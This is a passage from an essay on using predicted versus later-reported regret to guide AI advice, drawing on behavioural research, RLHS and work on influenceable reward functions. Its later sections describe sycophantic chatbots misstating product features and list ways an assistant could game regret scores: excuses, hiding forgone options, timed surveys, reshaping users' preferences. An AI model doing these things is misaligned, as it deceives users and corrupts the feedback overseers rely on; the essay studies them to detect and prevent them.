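The best reason to follow a later report is that the person giving it knows how the choice turned out. Following it also fits the view that what benefits a person is how their life feels. Dolan and Kahneman (2008) argue in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* that decision utility is unlikely to provide meaningful data about what different experiences are like. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) suggest in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* that measuring experience directly could avoid the errors people make when they underestimate how well they will adapt. *Back to Bentham?* is more cautious, since its analysis applies only where someone has already judged experience to be the right standard.

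The main difficulty with this approach is that people adapt to bad outcomes, so it can overlook the harm. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that people with paraplegia or kidney failure report moods close to those of healthy people. A government that counted only mood might therefore treat a rise in paraplegia as no loss. An assistant that counted only regret after a year would likewise find no loss in a failed move that the person had stopped regretting.

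Better measurement doesn't seem to remove this problem. When Loewenstein and Ubel's team telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, they told half that the call came from their own clinic and half that it came from university researchers surveying the area. Both halves reported the same satisfaction with life, so patients probably weren't overstating their satisfaction to their clinic. Dialysis patients and healthy people gave similar overall ratings of their mood, and the difference was also small when both groups recorded their mood for a week whenever a handheld device beeped, so the use of overall ratings doesn't explain the similarity. The patients' contentment seems real, so the question is how much it should count.

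A later report can also misrepresent the experience it describes. Kahneman describes two patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The 22-minute examination involved more pain at every level of intensity than the 8-minute one, but the patient who had the shorter one remembered it as worse because it ended at a very painful moment. In a trial with 682 patients, researchers left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of them, and those patients later rated the procedure more favourably. Similarly, someone whose ten bad months in a new city ended with two good ones might report less regret than someone who left after three bad months. This is a guess, since a colonoscopy is short and nobody in these studies rated regret.

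People who have lived through an outcome can disagree with each other. Looking back, patients whose colostomies had been reversed rated the loss of quality of life at about twice what current patients did. According to Brazier and colleagues, there is some evidence that people who have had mental health problems rate such problems as worse than the public does. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a user who fears becoming depressed in a new city is exaggerating.

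### If neither governs

Kahneman once believed that well-being was experience added up over time. By the time of his lecture he had abandoned this view as untenable, and thought that both how people feel and what they think of their lives matter. Loewenstein and Ubel also end up combining the two. On this view, a recommendation should serve the user's informed goals, meaning what they would want if they understood what each outcome is like. The user's prediction is evidence of what they care about, and other people's later reports are evidence of how the outcomes feel. The assistant could describe an ordinary week for people whose moves failed, then ask the user again how much they would regret failing.

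However, it is hard to know when somebody is well enough informed. People who hear a treatment's risks before its benefits choose differently from people who hear the benefits first, and a recommender has to present one or the other first. Kahneman also admits that there is no obvious way to weight the two measures. An assistant that treats both as evidence still has to weigh a strong wish to avoid an outcome against reports that the outcome is bearable.

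The later rating may not be evidence about the user's goals. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, distinguishes between using well-being surveys to find out whether people have got what they wanted and using them to find out how people feel. These differ because people want things outside their own minds. The user with the sick father wants him to be well cared for, and low regret among other movers is almost no evidence about his care. Reports of experience also have no clear advantage in accuracy. *Are subjective well-being measures any better than decision utility measures?*, a reply to an article by Dolan, accepts much of the criticism of decision utility but finds no definitive evidence that well-being measures are better.

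### If an option has to pass both

An assistant could instead recommend an option only if the user's predicted regret, after correction, and the regret reported by people who have lived with the outcome are both acceptable. This rule could block a choice that the user expects to regret because it offends their values, even if most people get over it, as well as one that the user feels relaxed about but others have bitterly regretted.

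The difficulty is that requiring both makes the assistant too cautious. Suppose each test wrongly rejects 20% of good options and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. Requiring an option to pass both lets through only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of the bad options, but it rejects

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

of the good ones. This is a reasonable price if a bad choice would be disastrous, but a high one for choosing a restaurant. Sometimes nothing passes. A user who dreads a failed move may also dread ten more years in the same job, and they can't avoid both moving and staying.

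### Choices that change what a person values

Another problem arises when the choice changes the user's goals. In her 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. They teach a person something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change the person's core preferences or goals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Falling in love for the first time is one example.

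In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have done it and say it's fabulous. They may be sincere, but they now have a vampire's tastes. Paul (2019) argues that no human can know beforehand what being a vampire is like, so an informed choice seems impossible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* applies the point to parenthood, where other people's testimony can't tell you what it will be like to be you after having a child.

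If this is right, reports from similar people are least helpful for some of life's biggest decisions. Parents can still tell a childless person how much sleep and money they lost, even if they can't convey what loving their child is like. Most job moves probably change a person much less than parenthood does, although emigrating might change them a lot.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. The person should judge how likely each outcome is by their present beliefs, but how good it is by a weighted average of how good each self would consider it.

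For a simplified example, suppose the user values staying at 60 and moving at 50. If they moved, they would come to value the move at 80, and if they stayed, they would come to value staying at 65. Ignore past selves, and let w be the weight of the present self. Then

value of moving = 50w + 80(1 − w)

value of staying = 60w + 65(1 − w)

With equal weights, moving is worth 65 and staying 62.5, so the user should move. If the present self has three quarters of the weight, moving is worth 57.5 and staying 61.25, so they should stay. The advice changes when the present self's weight, w, rises above 0.6. Following only the prediction means setting w to 1, and following only the later report means setting it to 0. To use the formula, the assistant still has to choose a weight and assume that a 60 from one self means the same as a 60 from another.

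A recommender also has to worry about changing the person's values. In later work, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection to judging a nudge, a gentle push towards one option, by whether people approve of it afterwards. If the nudge leads to a transformative experience, they may approve only because the experience changed their values. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue more broadly that AI systems help to form the preferences they are supposed to serve. They want people to endorse changes to their preferences on reflection, and limits on manipulation. Since the endorsement may itself result from the change, the limits seem the more important safeguard.

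### Four questions for the assistant

Each of the four positions suits some choices better than others, and none works for every choice. The procedure below is an inference from this evidence, not an established method, and no study has tested whether it improves recommendations.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo the choice cheaply? | Suggest a trial, and let the user's own later report decide | Ask for stronger evidence before recommending it |
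| Would the user still want to avoid the bad outcome if they knew they would feel fine within a year? | Treat the prediction at least partly as a value, and don't discount that part | Treat it as a forecast of feeling, and correct it |
| Do people tend to endorse whichever option they took? | Compare other results that matter to the user, such as health or money | Endorsement may help to rank the options |
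| Are there reports from similar people, including some who chose differently? | Use them to estimate how each outcome feels | Rely more on the user's prediction, and tell them how uncertain it is |

The third question follows from Harman's argument that later gladness can be a poor guide if people would be glad either way. If the answers support different advice, a value the user has stated should usually outweigh other people's feelings, because those people may not have shared that value. But users can mistake dread for principle, so the assistant should ask what the value is. An answer like "I promised my father I'd stay nearby" is more convincing evidence of a value than "It just seems wrong."

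### A sofa the shop will take back

Suppose a user is considering a $1,200 sofa that the shop will collect for free within 30 days if they change their mind. The later report should count for more here, because the user can give it before the choice becomes final and a mistake costs little. The assistant could suggest buying the sofa and ask how they feel about it in the third week.

"How comfortable were you last night?" is a better question than "How much do you like your sofa?" because it is about using the sofa rather than owning it. Kahneman describes research by Jing Xu and Norbert Schwarz, who asked drivers how much pleasure they got from their cars. Their answers correlated at 0.35 with the car's value. But when drivers rated how much they had enjoyed that morning's commute, the correlation was zero. People seem to get pleasure from an expensive car mainly when they think about the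 car.

The prediction should count for more if the user is unlikely to return the sofa even if they dislike it. Gilbert and Ebert suspect that most dissatisfied customers never return what they bought, so the assistant should ask whether the user has ever sent back anything that large. The prediction should also count for more if the user would have to borrow money for the sofa after promising themselves not to take on debt.

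### A habit the user wants to break

Suppose a user wants to stop drinking in the evenings and asks whether to keep wine in the house. The assistant should advise against it. The user's morning prediction that they would regret drinking should count for more than what they report after two glasses, because the prediction expresses a goal they have chosen.

The clear-headed moment isn't always obvious. Loewenstein and Ubel imagine an alcoholic who wants to be stopped from drinking again just after satisfying a craving, but wants a drink as soon as the craving returns. The smokers Chun and colleagues studied, however, reported less regret just after a cigarette than they predicted for the next one. Loewenstein and Ubel discuss a proposal to ignore choices people make while their brain is malfunctioning, but doubt that anyone can identify those choices in practice. They suspect that people side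 with the calmer self because they believe it will be better off in the long run.

A later report can still help if the user has had time to think. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) suggest showing people a summary of a month's recommendations and use, then asking how well it matches their goals. A user who reviewed a month of evenings this way might decide that two glasses on Saturdays are fine. If they repeatedly reached that conclusion while sober, it should replace the earlier prediction. The discovery that only their partner wanted them to stop should also replace it.

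A lack of regret is weaker evidence. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suspect that some addicts don't regret their addiction because they remember how intense the pleasure was and neglect how long the milder misery lasted. The assistant could ask how many evenings the user enjoyed and how many mornings they felt ill.

### The job move

The assistant should first find out why the user predicts a regret of 6. If they fear loneliness or embarrassment, it should correct the forecast and give more weight to reports from similar people who moved and who stayed. If they would be leaving a sick father, their own prediction should count for more, even if other people who moved are happy.

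The reports should cover ordinary days as well as regret. Kahneman and a colleague found that people in California were no happier than people elsewhere, although most people in both groups thought Californians were happier. The climate comes to mind when someone asks about California, but residents don't think about it much. A user choosing between cities may make the same mistake about the sea or the mountains, so the assistant should ask people who have moved about commuting, working hours and time with friends. Even these may matter less than the user expects. Kahneman reports that American women spent about 18% of their time in an unpleasant state, and estimates that removing all commuting would reduce this to about 16.5%.

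If the old employer will hold the user's post for six months, the user can try the move. Their own report shortly before the six months end should then count for more than their prediction or other people's ratings. If nobody will hold the post and the assistant has heard only from people who moved, it should give the user's corrected prediction more weight and admit that it doesn't know how similar people who stayed have fared.

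### An operation that surgeons can't reverse

The assistant should recommend a non-urgent operation, such as cosmetic surgery, only if it passes both tests. The user's prediction of regret should be enough to block a recommendation even if most patients are content, and it should count for more if it expresses a value. Reports of lasting regret from similar patients should also be enough, because the user can wait and a mistake is permanent. The surveys of cancer patients found that strong regret isn't rare after serious medical decisions.

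The assistant shouldn't assume that patients adapt to every bad result. Kahneman lists chronic pain, depression and loud noise as exceptions, because people can't stop paying attention to them. If the user's main fear is chronic pain, the assistant has little reason to lower their prediction.

The case changes if refusing surgery also does permanent harm. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment with two operations for colon cancer. Both cure 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20% die. With the second, 16% die and 4% survive with a complication, such as a colostomy or a wound infection that takes a year to heal. More than 90% of people said they would prefer each complication to death, but most chose the first operation, which causes more deaths.

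If a user would rather live with a complication than die, the assistant should recommend the operation with fewer deaths, no matter how much the user expects to regret a complication. The user's own ranking of the outcomes supports that choice. Later reports should count for more than predictions in describing life with a complication, but the user's values should decide how to rank that life against death.

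A few people said they would rather die than live with a colostomy or a long infection. The assistant should tell a user who says this that people with colostomies report nearly normal moods, and that the typical patient would give up 15% of their remaining life to be rid of one. It should give these findings before any patient's story, since Loewenstein and Ubel warn that vivid testimonials can lead people to ignore statistics. The user is still entitled to refuse. Loewenstein and Ubel think a decision aid should tell people how outcomes will feel without forcing them to choose on that basis.

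## Building regret reports into AI systems

An assistant advising one user can ask what that person means by a predicted regret of 6. But to learn from thousands of users, it has to turn their reports into a score, and training then makes advice that scores well more common. If the score rewards the wrong thing, later users get worse advice.

### What recommenders ask their users

In 2021, Stray and colleagues proposed asking people to look back over a month of recommendations. Some technology companies had already used versions of this idea, sometimes called "the regret test". One argument for it was that many people say they watch more television than they approve of in retrospect.

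Stray and colleagues also described how large platforms handled problems such as clickbait. After noticing a problem, designers trained a model to recognise it from examples that people had labelled, then changed the rankings to show less of it. This approach deals with one problem at a time and can create another. For example, a platform that switches from rewarding clicks to rewarding time spent in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction.

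Two recent video systems measure satisfaction much sooner than a month later. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The platform shows the question on only about 0.5% of views, because it interrupts people. *SaFRO* (2026), a system for searching short videos, instead infers satisfaction from behaviour, such as how long people take to search again, and gives no credit for a search that they had to reword. Its designers think that long-term use of the service is a better sign of satisfaction, but that this information is too noisy and arrives too late. Neither system would detect the regret of somebody who enjoyed each of forty videos but wished they had spent the evening differently.

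Asking people repeatedly is possible but difficult. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender for research that regularly surveys its readers. The POPROX team knew of little or no published research on how people's experience of a recommender changes over time. Because the readers are unpaid volunteers, the team uses only one question for each thing it measures. It was also considering whether it would have to pay people to finish the surveys.

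The word "regret" is also confusing in this field because much of the research on recommenders uses it to mean the reward a system loses while it is still learning which options work best. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) uses it for what the user lost by following a recommendation, and notes that few studies do this. That is closer to what matters for the job move, but it is still a loss rather than a feeling, and someone can lose a lot by following advice and never regret it.

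### What people have regretted so far

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, to see which kinds users rated highly. They looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people into false beliefs, or in which people handed it moral judgments or important personal decisions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

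Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs had an above-average share of thumbs up. The share was well below average where people seemed to have acted against their own values. The low ratings are partly circular, since the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases, and people who have just voiced regret are unlikely to approve of the conversation. The finding about false beliefs is more useful because nothing in the ratings indicated a problem.

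The ratings don't prove that people prefer harmful advice, because each covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict the answers people would prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers collected 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of harmful answers much.

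Among users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, some blamed the assistant for making them do stupid things, and others blamed themselves for not trusting their own intuition. This fits the guess that having an adviser to blame doesn't spare people from self-blame, though the evidence comes from about 50 conversations. Sharma and colleagues show what small percentages can mean by imagining a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. If its users behaved like Claude's, 18,000 conversations a day (0.018%) would show signs that people had acted against their values.

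People happened to leave these remarks in a chat, so the remarks can't show how many people followed advice and regretted it. It is also often unclear who followed the advice. According to *Tailored to you*, people adopted moral advice from AI less often when it was poorly justified. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants found the chatbots more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the three conditions.

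Advice about a donation may have less influence than advice about a career. Still, to learn from regret, an assistant has to ask whether the user followed its suggestion. Otherwise it may blame its advice for a decision the user would have made anyway.

### Rating advice once the outcome is known

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If they judge advice before anyone has acted on it, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess.

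Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose an alternative called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It works as follows:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant and acts on its advice, for example by buying a television.
2. A second model, the world model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the feature the user needed.
3. An evaluator, who may be a person or another language model, learns this outcome and then rates the advice. This rating is hindsight feedback.
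4. Training makes advice with good hindsight ratings more likely.

The job move shows why the order matters. Suppose again that staying is worth 60 points to the user, a successful move 100 and a failed move 30, and leave regret out of it. Suppose also that the move has only a 30% chance of success. An honest assistant gives this figure, so the user expects 51 points from moving and stays, which is worth 60. Another assistant claims that the chance is 80%. The user now expects

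0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 86

and moves. If users rate the advice straight away, the exaggeration wins by 86 to 60. If a world model simulates many such moves with the correct 30%, their average value is

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51

and the honest advice wins by 60 to 51.

For this to work, the assistant's claims must not affect the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's input. The world model may still be wrong about the chance of success, but the assistant then can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating to the user.

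They tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, such as three televisions. The user had to ask about them. The user could then buy one or none, and the researchers calculated how well the choice had served them:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature
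- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid

A user who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would therefore score 0.8.

For the main results, a larger language model played both the user and the world model. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. As they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the users' real benefit fell below zero. In one example, a user needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

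Training a model on hindsight ratings for shopping also seemed to make it more accurate outside shopping. On a benchmark's tests for false or invented statements, where higher scores are better, the model averaged 0.44 originally, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. These were small models even at the time, and the results may not carry over to the much larger ones people now ask for advice.

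### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use one of the two shopping chatbots. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret.

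| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. Afterwards the first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, and the chatbots differed in later ratings, real benefit and regret, each by far too much to be chance. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect bad advice when the user can't check it.

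It is weaker evidence about regret as a feeling. Nobody had spent their own money on a television they wanted, and returning a product that lacks the required feature is simply sensible. People also made the choice soon after learning the outcome, so they had no time to get used to an unsuitable television.

The regret rates probably cover only people who bought something. If 64% of everybody who used the first chatbot had bought an unsuitable product, the average benefit could have been at most

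0.64 × (−1) + 0.36 × 1 = −0.28

but it was −0.16. (Another possibility is that some people returned products that met the requirement.) If only buyers count, the two groups may not be quite alike, because an honest chatbot helps people decide to buy nothing when nothing suits them.

People who didn't buy anything learned no more about the products they turned down. If a chatbot wrongly told a shopper that none of the televisions had 8K resolution, and the shopper left without one, they would have nothing to return and might be grateful for the warning. A system that used regret reports to score advice about job moves could do well by talking everybody out of moving. To prevent this, the evaluator would also have to see how the option the user turned down would have gone.

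### Simulating a year instead of a purchase

A database can show whether a television has 8K resolution, but it is much harder to simulate how much somebody will regret a failed move after a year. The simulated rating is itself a prediction of regret, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the user's own prediction.

Suppose a language model simulates a user whose move failed a year ago. If the model has learned mainly from what people write about imagined failures, it may give a regret rating of 6. That rating leaves out adaptation and rationalization, and training on it makes the assistant too cautious. If the model has learned from people looking back on real failures, it may give a 3. That could be an accurate forecast of what a user would say, but the assistant would then get credit for the user's ability to adapt and rationalize. A more accurate simulation fixes the excess caution but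 not the misplaced credit.

In the method of Liang and colleagues, the world model isn't given the assistant's claims, but the evaluator considers both the outcome and the earlier conversation. An assistant could therefore prepare an excuse by remarking that even experts can't predict which firms will do well. The simulated move would fail just as often, but the evaluator might blame the assistant and the decision less. Nobody seems to have tested whether training would encourage this.

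One partial remedy is to simulate facts but not feelings. The world model could estimate the user's pay, hours, commute and chance of still having the job after a year, and the user could then say how good or bad that year would be. Developers can check such estimates against what happens to real users. They could also check simulated regret, but they would have to wait until a year after a failed move to compare it with people's answers. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages over a long time.

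### Limiting later dissatisfaction

Instead of maximising a later rating, a developer could require it not to be too bad. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran include such a rule, called reflective endorsement. An AI system may try to improve a person's well-being only in ways that satisfy

dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the person's final preferences ≤ tolerance

Dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back, would prefer that events had gone differently in some way that was readily available. In the job move, the assistant might have to keep the user's dissatisfaction after a year at or below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, how much of it to tolerate and which parts of the past count as changeable. The rule is part of a mathematical sketch, and they haven't tested it on a real system.

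Because the rule refers to "final preferences", the assistant can satisfy it by changing what the user values. Suppose the user loses a career they cared about because of the move. By their original values their dissatisfaction is 4, so the assistant breaks the rule. But if the assistant spends the year persuading them that ambition is shallow, they might rate their dissatisfaction at 1 by the end. The assistant would then pass, although their career is no better.

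*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. A reward function scores how good each of a system's actions is. Standard methods use a single reward function for a person, but the paper lets that function change over time and lets the system's actions change it.

In their example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and as he is now he would give it −100 each time. But after seeing them once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives each showing +100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories three times, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

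| Who judges | First time | Second time | Third time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is each time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system that follows Bob's reactions as they occur needs at least three turns to gain from changing him, while one that follows his final judgment needs only one. Regret reported after a year is a final judgment, so a system trained to minimise it could gain by making users easy to satisfy.

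Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this third row too, because people judge an answer after reading it. RLHF could therefore reward flattery or an authoritative tone as well as good answers. Simulating the outcome reduces the gain from false predictions but doesn't remove the gain from changing the person who judges.

Following only the original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would come to hate being one. A system that followed only his original preference would push him into poetry and keep him there.

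### Can other limits close the gap?

Kanwal and Tran rely on both reflective endorsement and a rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate. The rule would forbid false excuses, but not necessarily silence. If the user has always underestimated what the old job would have paid, an assistant that never mentions the pay doesn't make that belief any less accurate.

Another rule, called bounded influence, compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as having very little help from AI. It limits both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. For example, suppose that without the assistant the user would give their career a weight of 60 out of 100 throughout the year. Suppose that the gap may never exceed 15 points and that the twelve monthly gaps may add up to at most 100. If the assistant lowers the weight by 1 point a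 month, the final gap is 12 and the sum is

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 12 = 78

so it passes. An assistant that lowers the weight by 8 points in the first month and holds it there also passes, with a gap of 8 and a sum of 96. Kanwal and Tran meant the limit on the gap to control how fast preferences change. As they have written it, it controls how far they move, and a sudden change can pass.

Both limits also compare average preferences, which could stay the same even if a system made some users more ambitious and others less so. Applying the limits requires estimating what the user would have wanted without the assistant, which a developer could do best by giving a random group of users less help.

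Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter test, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person has or could come to have. This resembles the rule of recommending an option only if it passes both the predicted and the later regret test, and it has the same drawback, since only doing nothing passes in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues admit that their test may be too restrictive, and Kanwal and Tran expect it would often recommend inaction. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a user who has asked for advice. If the assistant refuses to answer, the user still has to decide, perhaps with an exaggerated fear of failing.

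No rule that uses only the scores can settle which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's scores could also fit a case where the influence seems desirable. For example, a child who hates the piano until a teacher's encouragement makes her love it could give the lessons the same −100 at first and +100 later. Most people would judge the teacher differently because of what the child gained and how the teacher changed her mind, neither of which is in the scores.

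### Lower regret without better outcomes

An assistant can lower regret dishonestly without planning to deceive anyone, because if training rewards low reported regret, it will strengthen whatever behavior lowers it. The following list is an inference from the research on regret, and nobody has shown that deployed systems do all of these things.

| What the assistant does | Why reported regret could fall | What would reveal it |
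|---|---|---|
| Supplies excuses | The user blames bad luck or somebody else | Users whom a separate survey reaches before they discuss the failure with the assistant report more regret |
| Hides the forgone option | The user doesn't learn that staying would have gone better | Regret rises when users learn how similar people who stayed have fared |
| Favours choices that are easy to justify | The user can say that anyone would have done the same | Recommendations shift towards famous employers or popular cities, but users' pay, health and hours don't improve |
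| Asks at the most favourable time | The user is still relieved, or hasn't heard the bad news yet | Users who answer on randomly chosen dates report more regret |
| Changes what the user wants | The user stops caring about what they lost | Users' stated priorities drift away from those of similar people who don't use the assistant |
| Discourages any risk | Fewer users have a failure to report | More users stay put, and those who stay do worse than similar people who moved |

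People seem to recover faster when they have an excuse. A realistic concern is that an AI adviser might lower regret simply by being easy to dismiss, like the computer in the personality study.

Hiding the forgone option doesn't always lower regret, since people who chose among many options may imagine the one they rejected as better than it was. An assistant could lower it more by reporting selectively, for example by mentioning layoffs at the user's old firm but not pay rises. An auditor could check for this by comparing the share of available good news about rejected options that the assistant passes on with the share of bad news.

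Manipulation through timing is the easiest kind to prevent. Reported regret can depend on when somebody asks, as it did among the smokers, so an assistant that chooses when to ask could change the result without changing anybody's life. Surveying people on fixed or random dates that the assistant can't alter prevents this.

The test for choices that are easy to justify needs more care. A famous employer may be a good recommendation because it offers more security. The warning sign is that regret falls while nothing else gets better. Suppose an update lowers average reported regret after a failed move from 4 to 3 on the scale from 1 to 7, and 40% of moves fail both before and after the update. Counting points above 1 as before, and assuming no regret after a success, the expected regret of a move falls from

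0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

That apparent improvement of a third may only mean that the assistant has become better at comforting people. If the failed moves are just as costly as before, its advice has not improved.

If a user really couldn't have known that the new office would close, an assistant should be able to comfort them by saying so, as a kind friend would. But the developer shouldn't count the effect of that comfort as evidence that the advice was good. The developer could avoid this by measuring regret in a separate survey before the assistant offers support, and by keeping those ratings out of the score for the supportive conversation. In an emergency, support should come first, even if this spoils the measurement.

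The score for advice could then rest mainly on results that the assistant can't change by reassuring the user, such as whether the user still has a job and can pay the rent. Regret would still help find harms that those results miss. For example, if movers earn more but report strong regret, somebody should ask them why.

### Repairing the damage

A system can also learn from a user's reactions without asking for a rating. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a system in advance to strike many balances between competing goals. The system would detect signs of displeasure, such as a facial expression or tone of voice, and switch to a balance that might suit the user better. The paper describes this design but does not test it.

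This could work for a cleaning robot that keeps interrupting dinner, because the robot can try again the next evening. It is much less suited to a decision like moving to another city for a job, which a user may make once in ten years. The assistant would also learn little about how the user will feel in a year from a grimace on the day the job falls through.

Harland and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can correct a mistake only after the system has made it, and that correcting the system's behaviour may not undo the harm. They suggest that such a system should also explain itself and make some kind of reparation. A user who reports a regret of 6 a month after following the assistant's advice gives it something to learn from, but may also need help getting their old job back while the employer is still holding the post.
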